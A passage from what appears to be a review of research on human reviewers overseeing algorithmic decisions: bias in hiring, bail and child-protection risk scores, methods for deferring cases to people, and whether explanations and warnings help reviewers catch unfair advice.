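Professionals working alone did no better than random selection, and advice did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by following the advice, although the gain shown in the table may be overstated because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on.

The advice rarely determined participants' choices. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they rated the two as equally fair even though the researchers had explained the difference.

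Weak advice still changed how male and female applicants fared. Participants working alone favoured women over men, after the researchers accounted for the applicants' other characteristics. This gap disappeared when participants had advice from the fair model. According to the 2024 paper, advice from the generic model turned it into a bias against women. The 2025 report describes this reversal among male participants and a smaller effect among female participants.

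The fair model did not remove nationality bias. German participants favoured German applicants both when working alone and when advised by the fair model. The generic model made participants less likely to choose Italians. This happened even among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. A discriminatory model can therefore make people discriminate more even if they largely ignore it, because a slight influence adds up when it always favours the same group.

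### Did reviewers reject fair advice to suit themselves?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences, which sounds like selective adherence. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a public summary of the project, similarly reports that people ignored advice "in line with their discriminatory preferences".

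Another result from the same experiment is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicants they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. These preferences helped predict their choices, but had about the same influence whether participants used the fair model, the generic model or no model.

The two findings are compatible if we separate how often people follow advice from how much it changes their choices. The table shows how often each of two hypothetical reviewers would choose a man over a woman.

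| Reviewer | No advice | Advice favours the man | Advice favours the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers men | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Prefers women | 40% | 45% | 35% |

The advice moves both reviewers by 5 points in either direction, and the difference between them is 20 points in every column. The reviewer who prefers men is therefore not adhering selectively, even though this reviewer follows the advice 65% of the time when it favours the man and only 45% of the time when it favours the woman. A reviewer who adhered selectively might go from choosing the man 60% of the time to 70% when the advice favoured him, and stay at 60% when it favoured the woman.

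The experiment's results mostly resemble the table. Participants made many of the choices they would have made without advice, and when those choices went against the advice, they counted as overrides that matched the participants' preferences. The generic model, which favoured men, influenced male participants more than female ones, which fits selective adherence better. But the experiment gives little reason to think that people tended to reject advice because it was fair. It also eases the worry that prejudiced reviewers might use a fair score as a baseline and adjust it more precisely in favour of the people they prefer.

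### Why these professionals resisted the advice

By contrast, participants' choices in the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues followed the AI's racial bias almost completely. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results, but neither tested these explanations separately.

The most important difference may be what participants had to choose between. The résumés came from about equally qualified men, so the advice could break a tie. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, one applicant might have a better education and the other a higher income, which gave participants their own reasons to prefer someone. They had also just written down their preferences, which the researchers then showed them in a table. Someone who has declared that education matters most may be reluctant to follow a recommendation that conflicts with that preference.

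The display could have strengthened this effect, because a row of grades shows reviewers exactly where the model's weighting differs from their own, which gives them more to dispute than a recommendation alone. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants objected to the weights the models gave some characteristics and doubted that an AI could judge an interview.

Money gave participants a reason to think about each choice and should also have encouraged them to use advice that would have raised their earnings. But they received no feedback during the task, so they could not learn that the model was better at the task than they were. The 13 professionals interviewed complained about the lack of feedback.

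Telling people about the discrimination may have made them wary of both models, because both descriptions mentioned gender and nationality. It did not make them warier of the model that discriminated than of the other. An employer could therefore disclose a model's bias and find that reviewers still follow the model as often as they would a fairer one.

Professional experience may also have made participants more confident in their own judgement, although their choices were no better than chance at this unfamiliar task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were not correspondingly more likely to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.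 If training has this effect on recruiters, it would protect applicants from a biased model but also reduce the benefit of a fair one.

### Overrides that widened gaps

Overrides can increase a racial gap in court decisions. In Kentucky, judges see a risk score and a recommendation when they decide whether a defendant must pay bail to leave jail before trial. Albright studied these decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). According to the summary of that study in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the racial gap in bail decisions was wider than the recommendations alone would have produced, and wider than before judges had the scores.

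*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two causes that Albright identified. When the score rated defendants as low or moderate risk, judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely.

The second cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Imagine two counties, each with 100 low-risk defendants whom the tool recommends releasing without bail:

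| County | White defendants | Black defendants | Recommendations followed | Released without bail: white / Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 90% | 72 / 18 |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 60% | 12 / 48 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 75% | 84 / 66 |

No judge in this example favours either race, but 84% of white defendants go home without bail compared with 66% of Black defendants. An auditor who checked each judge separately would find nothing wrong. A bank could have the same problem if officers in one branch follow a lending model closely, officers in another often reject its selections, and the branches serve different groups.

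In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most. This is evidence against relying on the scores as much as against overriding them. Judges also tended to be lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool often rated as high-risk. Those overrides made outcomes for young and older people more equal than following the scores would have, although the young defendants did have a high risk of reoffending. Whether the leniency corrected a bias depends on whether youth should reduce a sentence.

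In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), members of the public, rather than judges, estimated the risk that defendants posed, with or without a score from a model. Seeing the score led them to make higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The experiment shows that people can use the same advice differently for different groups, but it cannot establish how often judges do so, because the participants had neither a judge's training nor responsibility for a real defendant.

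Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The first, with 605 people, tested for over-reliance and found that participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, and also found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it was about. They did this equally for algorithmic and human advice, so the selectivity was not specific to AI.

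The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants who had not heard of it. Together, the three experiments support the claim that people sometimes adhere selectively, but not that every reviewer will.

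Reviewers may also favour, for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, advice that agrees with their judgement. Selten and colleagues reported in 2023 that frontline public officials trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment". An experienced caseworker who trusts a score more when it fits the facts of the case may be using it sensibly. Selective adherence becomes unfair when the advice confirms a belief about the person's group.

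### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

In August 2016, the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, staff decide whether to investigate the family. The tool uses records from several public services to give the report a score from 1 to 20, partly based on the risk that a court will remove a child from the home. For the highest scores, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

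An investigation can get a family help, but it can also be intrusive and frightening. A racial gap in investigations may therefore mean that staff investigate one group too often, overlook children in another, or respond to real differences in risk.

For more than a year, a technical fault sometimes made the tool read information in a family's records as zero and display the wrong score. The county later calculated the correct scores. To see whether staff could recognise mistakes, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the displayed scores, using reports on which staff had a choice.

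Staff caught many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. When the tool displayed the default to investigate, they investigated 66% of cases overall, but only 57% of those where the default was a mistake. They were less successful with other scores that were too high, which they mostly treated like correct ones.

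The outcomes of the investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for raising the low scores. Among investigated reports in the same range, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. The investigators who visited the families did not see the tool's score, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

Correcting these errors did little for racial equality. After the county introduced the tool, the share of reports that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the disparity. Correcting a model's mistakes reduces a disparity only if the mistakes contribute to it, so this result would be expected if the faults affected both groups and staff corrected them about equally well in each.

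### Did the workers narrow the racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues estimated how the tool would have performed by itself, assuming it would order an investigation for every score of 15 or more, the range it labels high-risk. They estimated that investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff actually made.

The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the new figures.

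| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff using the tool produced a gap less than half as large as the tool alone would have. In the original analysis, staff had a smaller gap than the tool alone at every cut-off score from 10 to 20, but the size of the difference varied with the cut-off. The chosen cut-off of 15 gave the tool one of its larger gaps.

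Staff could have achieved this without detecting racial bias. Suppose that, for both races, they had dropped 37% of the investigations the tool would have ordered and added investigations for 23% of the children it would have passed over. The formula for evenly spread overrides gives a gap of 17.9 × (1 − 0.37 − 0.23), or about 7.2 points. The investigation rates would be 50.2% for Black children and 43.0% for white children, almost exactly the real figures. The totals are not enough to determine whether staff overrode the tool at equal rates for both races, but they are consistent with staff often disagreeing with it for reasons unrelated to race.

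The workers' own accounts are consistent with this. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff members, and according to a post by the research lab GroupLens (2022), most described the smaller gap as an unintended result of looking at each family's whole situation.

Random overrides would also have narrowed the gap, so the quality of the decisions matters too. The original analysis found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, while the corrected one found staff 2 points more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Both figures are close to chance. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate, partly because an investigation can change what happens to a child. The better evidence that staff used judgement is that, when the scores were faulty, they picked out children whom the agency later decided to help.

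The comparison also doesn't show whether staff do better with the tool than without it, which is what a county considering one would want to know. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the tool-only policy "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use the tool that way. They studied 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019, with the tool in use for about the last third of that period. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points.

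The corrected figures in the table show a change of less than one point, but they count children instead of reports and cover a shorter period. Rittenhouse and colleagues also accounted for time trends and allegation type in some estimates. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, so a replication by others would be useful.

Most of the improvement they found was in high-scoring reports, where investigation is the default and an exception needs approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that investigations of such reports increased for both races, slightly more for white children. Restricting discretion therefore probably accounts for at least some of the smaller gap. People in Allegheny County appear to have reduced the disparity that the tool would have caused by itself, and the tool's default probably also reduced a disparity in their decisions.

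### Evidence from randomised trials

In a comparison over time, some other change can look like the effect of a tool. Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by randomising which families' reports came with a score. Their trial covered 4,681 children in another US county, where teams of about five social workers decide whether to investigate. The teams could ignore the scores, none of which automatically triggered an investigation.

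Children whose reports came with a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That estimate is only marginally significant, but a combined measure of harm also improved. The agency investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were doing well, without investigating more families overall.

Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average predicted risk than other children with similar risk, but they investigated the two groups at similar rates when they had the score. This result is fragile because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of those reductions was statistically significant.

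Grimon and Mills could not let the score decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They found that teams using the score would probably have done better than the score alone, both for children's safety and for equality. In their estimates, people protected Hispanic and low-income families from excessive investigations that the model would have recommended, while the model reduced people's excessive investigation of low-risk Black children. This is the most direct evidence that people and a model can correct each other's biases, although the score-only results are simulated.

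*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports a trial in a Wisconsin court. Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them, but it may have widened an existing difference between decisions for men and women. The trial involved only one judge, so it shows that a score can make little difference, but not how often this happens.

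### Information the model lacked

The child-protection workers had useful information that the score left out. They heard or read the allegation and could open the family's records to see what an entry meant. One worker told Cheng and colleagues that a parent's prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that counts past contact with the courts may give that entry weight in every case. If Black families have more such entries, a worker who ignores the irrelevant ones will narrow the racial gap without considering race.

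In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the social workers' notes suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on such information. When they had the score, they wrote more about family structure and how circumstances had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where the team was unsure.

The Joint Research Centre's researchers deliberately gave participants the same six facts that the generic model used, so an override could only reflect a different view of how much each fact should count. The fair model used four of those facts, and the only extra information its users had was the applicant's gender and nationality, which the researchers wanted to keep out of the decision. An employer that hides protected attributes from a model but shows them to reviewers creates the same situation, unless the reviewers also learn something relevant to the job.

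Extra information is not enough to remove bias, however. Kentucky's judges could also consider circumstances that the score left out, and the racial gap grew. Whether reviewers use such information consistently matters too. A judge who looks for reasons to distrust a low score only when the defendant is Black treats people unequally, even if some of those reasons are valid.

Working with others may make biased overrides less likely. In Allegheny County, a supervisor made the final decision on another person's recommendation and had to document the reasons for overriding the default. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score improved equality more in larger teams. Neither study randomly assigned these arrangements, so larger teams or closer supervision may have coincided with something else that helped.

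The workers could also correct the tool in both directions because they saw both low-scoring and high-scoring reports, whereas the bank's loan officers see only the applicants the model selects.

Finally, the Allegheny staff whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned to assess families before the county introduced a score. They knew how to read the original records, which the tool did not replace with its own summary. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would catch as many errors. If a bank trains new officers on its model's scores from their first day, their judgement may not be independent enough to correct the model.

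## Choosing which cases people review

Few organisations have enough staff to study every case, so they need a way to choose which ones a person reviews. At the bank, officers see only the applicants the model selects. Under *deferral*, the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person, who may also see applicants the model would have rejected.

### Sending the cases the model is unsure about

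The simplest rule relies on the model's confidence. Suppose a lending model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. It rejects applicants below 40%, approves those above 60%, and passes everyone in between to a loan officer. A wider band gives officers more cases to review.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a rule of this kind for a model that detects animals in wildlife camera pictures. They tried many pairs of thresholds on past pictures and looked for the most accurate pair that kept the volunteers' workload within a limit. In the past data, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 99.4% of the time, because people and the model often made different mistakes.

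The rule cannot catch mistakes that a model makes confidently. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts on which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. For instance, a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs may instead learn to detect the chest tubes doctors use to treat it, and so miss untreated patients.

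When the models answered only the cases in which they had higher confidence, their average accuracy rose on all five collections. But on one collection, accuracy fell for the group with the lowest accuracy. On another, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. At the bank, a reliable young applicant whom the model gives a 10% chance of repaying would never reach an officer.

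Jones and colleagues got better results by first training models to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. However, this training requires a record of each person's group, which developers may not have.

### Learning when a person would do better

A rule based on confidence also ignores who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at recognising an unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They proposed *learning to defer*, in which developers train the model on past cases to minimise the cost of the final decisions, whoever makes them. Written as a cost, their objective is

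total cost = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ) + sᵢγ] + αR.

For each past case i, yᵢ is the true outcome, mᵢ is the model's prediction and dᵢ is the person's decision. The switch sᵢ is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it defers. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction or decision was, so the formula charges the model's loss on cases it keeps and the person's loss on cases it passes on. The charge γ covers the cost of each deferral, such as the officer's time. R measures unfairness in the final decisions, and α sets how much it counts. Madras and colleagues base R on equalized odds:

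R = ½ (|FPRₐ − FPR_b| + |FNRₐ − FNR_b|),

where FPR is a group's false positive rate, FNR is its false negative rate (the share of suitable people rejected), and a and b are the two groups.

If the person's expected loss is the same in every case, the first part of the formula reduces to the simple rule of deferring when the model is unsure. Learning to defer is useful when people are better at some cases than others.

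In a hypothetical example, there are 100 experienced and 100 young applicants, and 50 in each group would repay. The model decides all the experienced applicants' cases, wrongly rejecting five and wrongly selecting five. Each mistake adds a penalty of 1 and each deferral adds 0.02. The weight on unfairness, α, is 100, so one percentage point of unfairness adds as much as one mistake. The table compares three ways of deciding the young applicants' cases.

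| Who decides on young applicants | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly selected | Mistakes, both groups | Cost of deferral | Cost of unfairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 12 | 34 | 0 | 14 | 48 |
| Careful officer | 7 | 7 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Officer biased against young people | 20 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 52 |

Deferring to the careful officer improves every measure but takes up the officer's time. The biased officer also makes fewer mistakes than the model, but all of those mistakes are rejections of young workers who would have repaid. Deferring to the biased officer brings the false negative rate to 40% for young workers and 10% for experienced ones, and the false positive rate to 0% and 10%, respectively. The gaps between the two groups average 20 percentage points.

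Without the fairness penalty, deferring to the biased officer would look worthwhile, because it has a cost of 32 compared with the model's 34. With the penalty, the model keeps the cases. This prevents the officer from making things worse, but the model still rejects 12 reliable young people.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS and patient health records, with simulated human decision makers. When the simulated person was strongly biased, the model learned to defer at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the bias. When the person was unreliable for one subgroup, such as younger defendants, the model deferred fewer of those cases, and the two together were more accurate than either alone.

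In these simulations, the program standing in for a judge had better information than any real judge has. It knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which was part of what the model had to predict.

### Several reviewers with different biases

Most organisations have more than one reviewer, and a case that one of them would judge unfairly could go to another. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a system that gives each person and the model a weight for every case and combines their answers. They also tried two fair versions, a *balanced* one that counts each group's losses equally, however many cases the group has, and a *minimax* one that tries to minimise the loss of the worst-served group.

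In the first test, the system identified offensive posts with the help of 20 simulated reviewers. Fifteen were less accurate on posts in African American English (AAE), and five were less accurate on other posts. The model alone was right 89% of the time. The basic system reached 92% and the minimax version 98%, with almost equal accuracy for both kinds of post.

Then the researchers paid 170 people to label 1,471 posts, with about ten people labeling each post. Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. Ninety-two people were more accurate on posts in other dialects, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on AAE posts, by an average of 7.1 points. The table shows how the system did with their labels.

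| Method | All posts | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Basic system | 85% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced version | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax version | 85% | 83% | 87% |

Deferral improved accuracy for both groups, but the four-point gap between them reversed without shrinking, from favouring AAE posts to favouring the others. Differences this small could be due to chance. The fair versions did no better than the basic one. A majority vote among everyone who had labelled a post was right about 87% of the time, so the system had no clear advantage in accuracy over asking ten people.

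Keswani and colleagues suspect they had too few past decisions, since each person had labelled only 50 to 100 posts. When they limited how many people the system could consult, it needed a committee of about 60 to match or beat the model alone. A bank with eight loan officers cannot form a committee that large, though it could collect thousands of decisions from each officer.

### When one group gets more uncertain predictions

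Deferral can treat groups differently even if every reviewer is fair. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, explain that a lender may have fewer records of some groups, or thinner and noisier credit histories for them, partly because of past discrimination. A model's confidence can also be accurate for the population as a whole but wrong for one group. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

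H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. If the bank defers whenever H is at least 0.9, it defers applicants with a p between about 32% and 68%. The rule does not mention age, but young applicants with short credit histories may fall into that range more often.

A model's uncertainty does not always differ much between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that track what pupils have learned abstained on about 20% of cases overall and 19–22% for each gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. An organisation therefore has to measure deferral rates for each group and look for the cause of any difference.

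Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions. *Selective abstention* hides the prediction and leaves the person to decide unaided, while *selective friction* shows it with a warning. They worked through hypothetical cases in lending and criminal sentencing, rather than running an experiment, and asked how Britain's Equality Act 2010 would apply.

They think direct discrimination is unlikely, because uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough stand-in for a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* is the greater risk. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Under abstention, some groups would more often face a slower decision that depends on which officer they get. A bank could defend abstention as a way to reduce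 mistakes, but it would need evidence that its officers do reduce them. It would also have to consider less discriminatory measures, such as correcting the model's confidence, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using friction.

Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally safer because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the model's information. They do not claim it leads to better decisions, since a warning might give a prejudiced officer a reason to overrule a favourable prediction.

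The argument is strongest for applicants whom the model would have approved at once. Applicants it would have rejected may benefit from a slower decision by an officer. So besides counting deferrals, the bank should compare what happens to deferred applicants in each group with what the model would have decided. Setting thresholds by group also carries a legal risk, because a rule that openly uses race or sex to send people to a different process looks more like direct discrimination.

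### Whether reviewers behave the same when cases are deferred to them

Learned deferral uses a person's past decisions to predict how they will decide the cases it sends them. Experiments with real people show that being part of such a system can change their decisions.

Bondi and colleagues asked people to judge 80 of the pictures their model had deferred, and varied the information shown with each picture. People were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. However, the researchers had chosen pictures on which the model was right only half the time. The result therefore doesn't clearly favour abstention over friction, because a more accurate model's predictions might have helped.

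*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for three possible causes. For diagnoses the AI tended to get wrong, their treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered only part of the lost accuracy. It also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated than they were without AI.

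The study did not compare groups of patients, but an effect like this could cause one group to miss treatment more often than another. If deferral raises the share of missed treatments by 10 percentage points, and a model defers on 30% of one group's cases and 10% of another's, the first group's overall share of missed treatments will be 2 points higher, even if clinicians treat all deferred patients alike.

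The mix of deferred cases also matters. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all the X-rays to people, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth" to see how a lopsided mix affects people. Participants who saw equal numbers of each classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw 90% smooth galaxies. People also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority. The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answer after giving it many times in a row. That explanation is tentative,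 and sorting galaxies is very different from judging people. But if most of the young applicants whom a model defers would repay, officers who expect a more even mix might reject too many of them.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right and defers to that reviewer less when their accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learned deferral in tests that used only simulated reviewers, some of whom followed the accuracy patterns of real annotators.

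### The records that deferral depends on

Deferral improves accuracy only if the reviewer does better than the model on the cases that reach them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) illustrates this with an environmental model that was right 92.7% of the time without review. Accuracy rose to 93.6% with a simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time. The paper recommends estimating reviewers' accuracy by auditing their decisions instead of assuming they are always right.

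Such an audit needs reliable outcomes, and a lender has outcomes only for the people it accepts. In the worked example, the biased officer selects 30 young applicants, all of whom repay. The careful officer selects 50, of whom 43 repay. On repayment records alone, the biased officer scores 100% and the careful officer 86%, because the records omit the 20 reliable people the biased officer rejected. A deferral system trained on these records would send more young applicants to the biased officer.

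When the recorded outcome is a biased opinion, such as a label from someone who mistook harmless dialect for abuse, a deferral system will send more cases to reviewers who share the bias.

The bank could reduce both problems by having several officers independently assess a random sample of applications, including some the model is confident about. It could then lend to a small random share of the applicants the officers reject and see who repays. Some of those loans would fail, so the bank would have to limit their size and avoid lending to anyone a default would ruin. Repeating the exercise regularly would also show whether officers' accuracy had changed since the bank trained the deferral rule.

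## Explanations, warnings and other help for reviewers

Loan officers still have to recognise unfair advice in whichever cases the bank passes to them. Designers and employers have tried to help reviewers by explaining scores with charts, adding warnings, rewording the advice, and offering training and bonuses.

### Explaining a recommendation

An *explanation* shows the inputs that most influenced a model's output. For a loan application it may be a chart with one bar per item, and for a text it may be highlighted words. Designers hope that a reviewer who sees a bad reason will reject the recommendation, even if the objection is never used to retrain the model.

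In the lending example, the model gives everyone in group B five points too few. If it subtracts the points for group membership itself, the officer will see a bar labelled with the group. If it subtracts them through postcodes, the bar will be labelled "postcode", and the officer must know which group lives there to recognise the bias.

A biased model may mislead reviewers even when its explanations show that its reasons are plainly bad. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed hospital patients with help from AI. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians saw explanations, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations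 raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Those figures describe only accuracy. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also measured gaps between groups. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. The AI's recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six, and every mistake fitted a stereotype. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

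One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third group saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". Everyone saw the same recommendations.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 57% to 59%, although participants earned a bonus for each right answer. But the explanations changed how the mistakes were split between men and women. Someone who followed every recommendation would have called 75% of the male teachers professors and none of the female ones, a gap of 75 points. Participants without explanations had a gap of only 19 points, and they also called female professors teachers more often than male ones, again by 19 points. The gendered highlights reduced both gaps, the second to about 10 points, while the job-related highlights widened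 both.

Gallaga found in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations than people who saw job-related words, but their overrides were no more accurate. The gaps shrank because participants became more willing to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one, not because their judgement improved. They mislabelled fewer female professors but more male ones.

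The job-related highlights should worry employers more than the gendered ones. A developer who removes gendered words from a model will get similar highlights, even if the model still makes stereotyped mistakes. Participants rated the model with job-related highlights 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the one with gendered highlights 2.5, although both gave identical advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help because they seldom let people check the answer. A loan officer can confirm from the file that an applicant missed two payments, but the file does not show whether that should lower the applicant's score by eight points or three.

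Results from medicine are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but this further gain could be due to chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, however, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. An employer therefore cannot assume that explanations will improve decisions, let alone make them fairer.

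### Warning people about a known bias

An employer that has found a bias can warn its reviewers about it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested such warnings with and without explanations. They asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model advising them approved 60% of men and 40% of women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender.

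After participants had judged ten applications, the researchers told them all that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the four-fifths standard. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applications. The table shows how each aid changed two things: participants' view of the model, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates in participants' own decisions.

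| Comparison | Gender visible | Only university visible |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone, compared with none | Noticed more unfairness; ratio fell | Noticed no more unfairness; ratio fell |
| Warning added, no explanation | No significant change | Noticed more unfairness only with the chart; ratio unchanged |
| Warning added to an explanation | Approved more women; ratio not significantly changed | Noticed more unfairness; ratio rose |
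| Explanation and warning, compared with neither | Noticed more unfairness; ratio unchanged | Noticed more unfairness; ratio unchanged |

Explanations alone led people to approve fewer women, even when the chart showed that the model was using gender. Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. People who saw no explanation judged colleges by their own impressions, for instance saying they had never heard of one. People who saw the model subtract points for a women's college sometimes wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college, mistaking the model's bias for information about the college.

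Explanations also made participants more accurate, but Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders so that 60% of the women and 40% of the men repaid late. Anyone who rejected more women would therefore tend to look more accurate.

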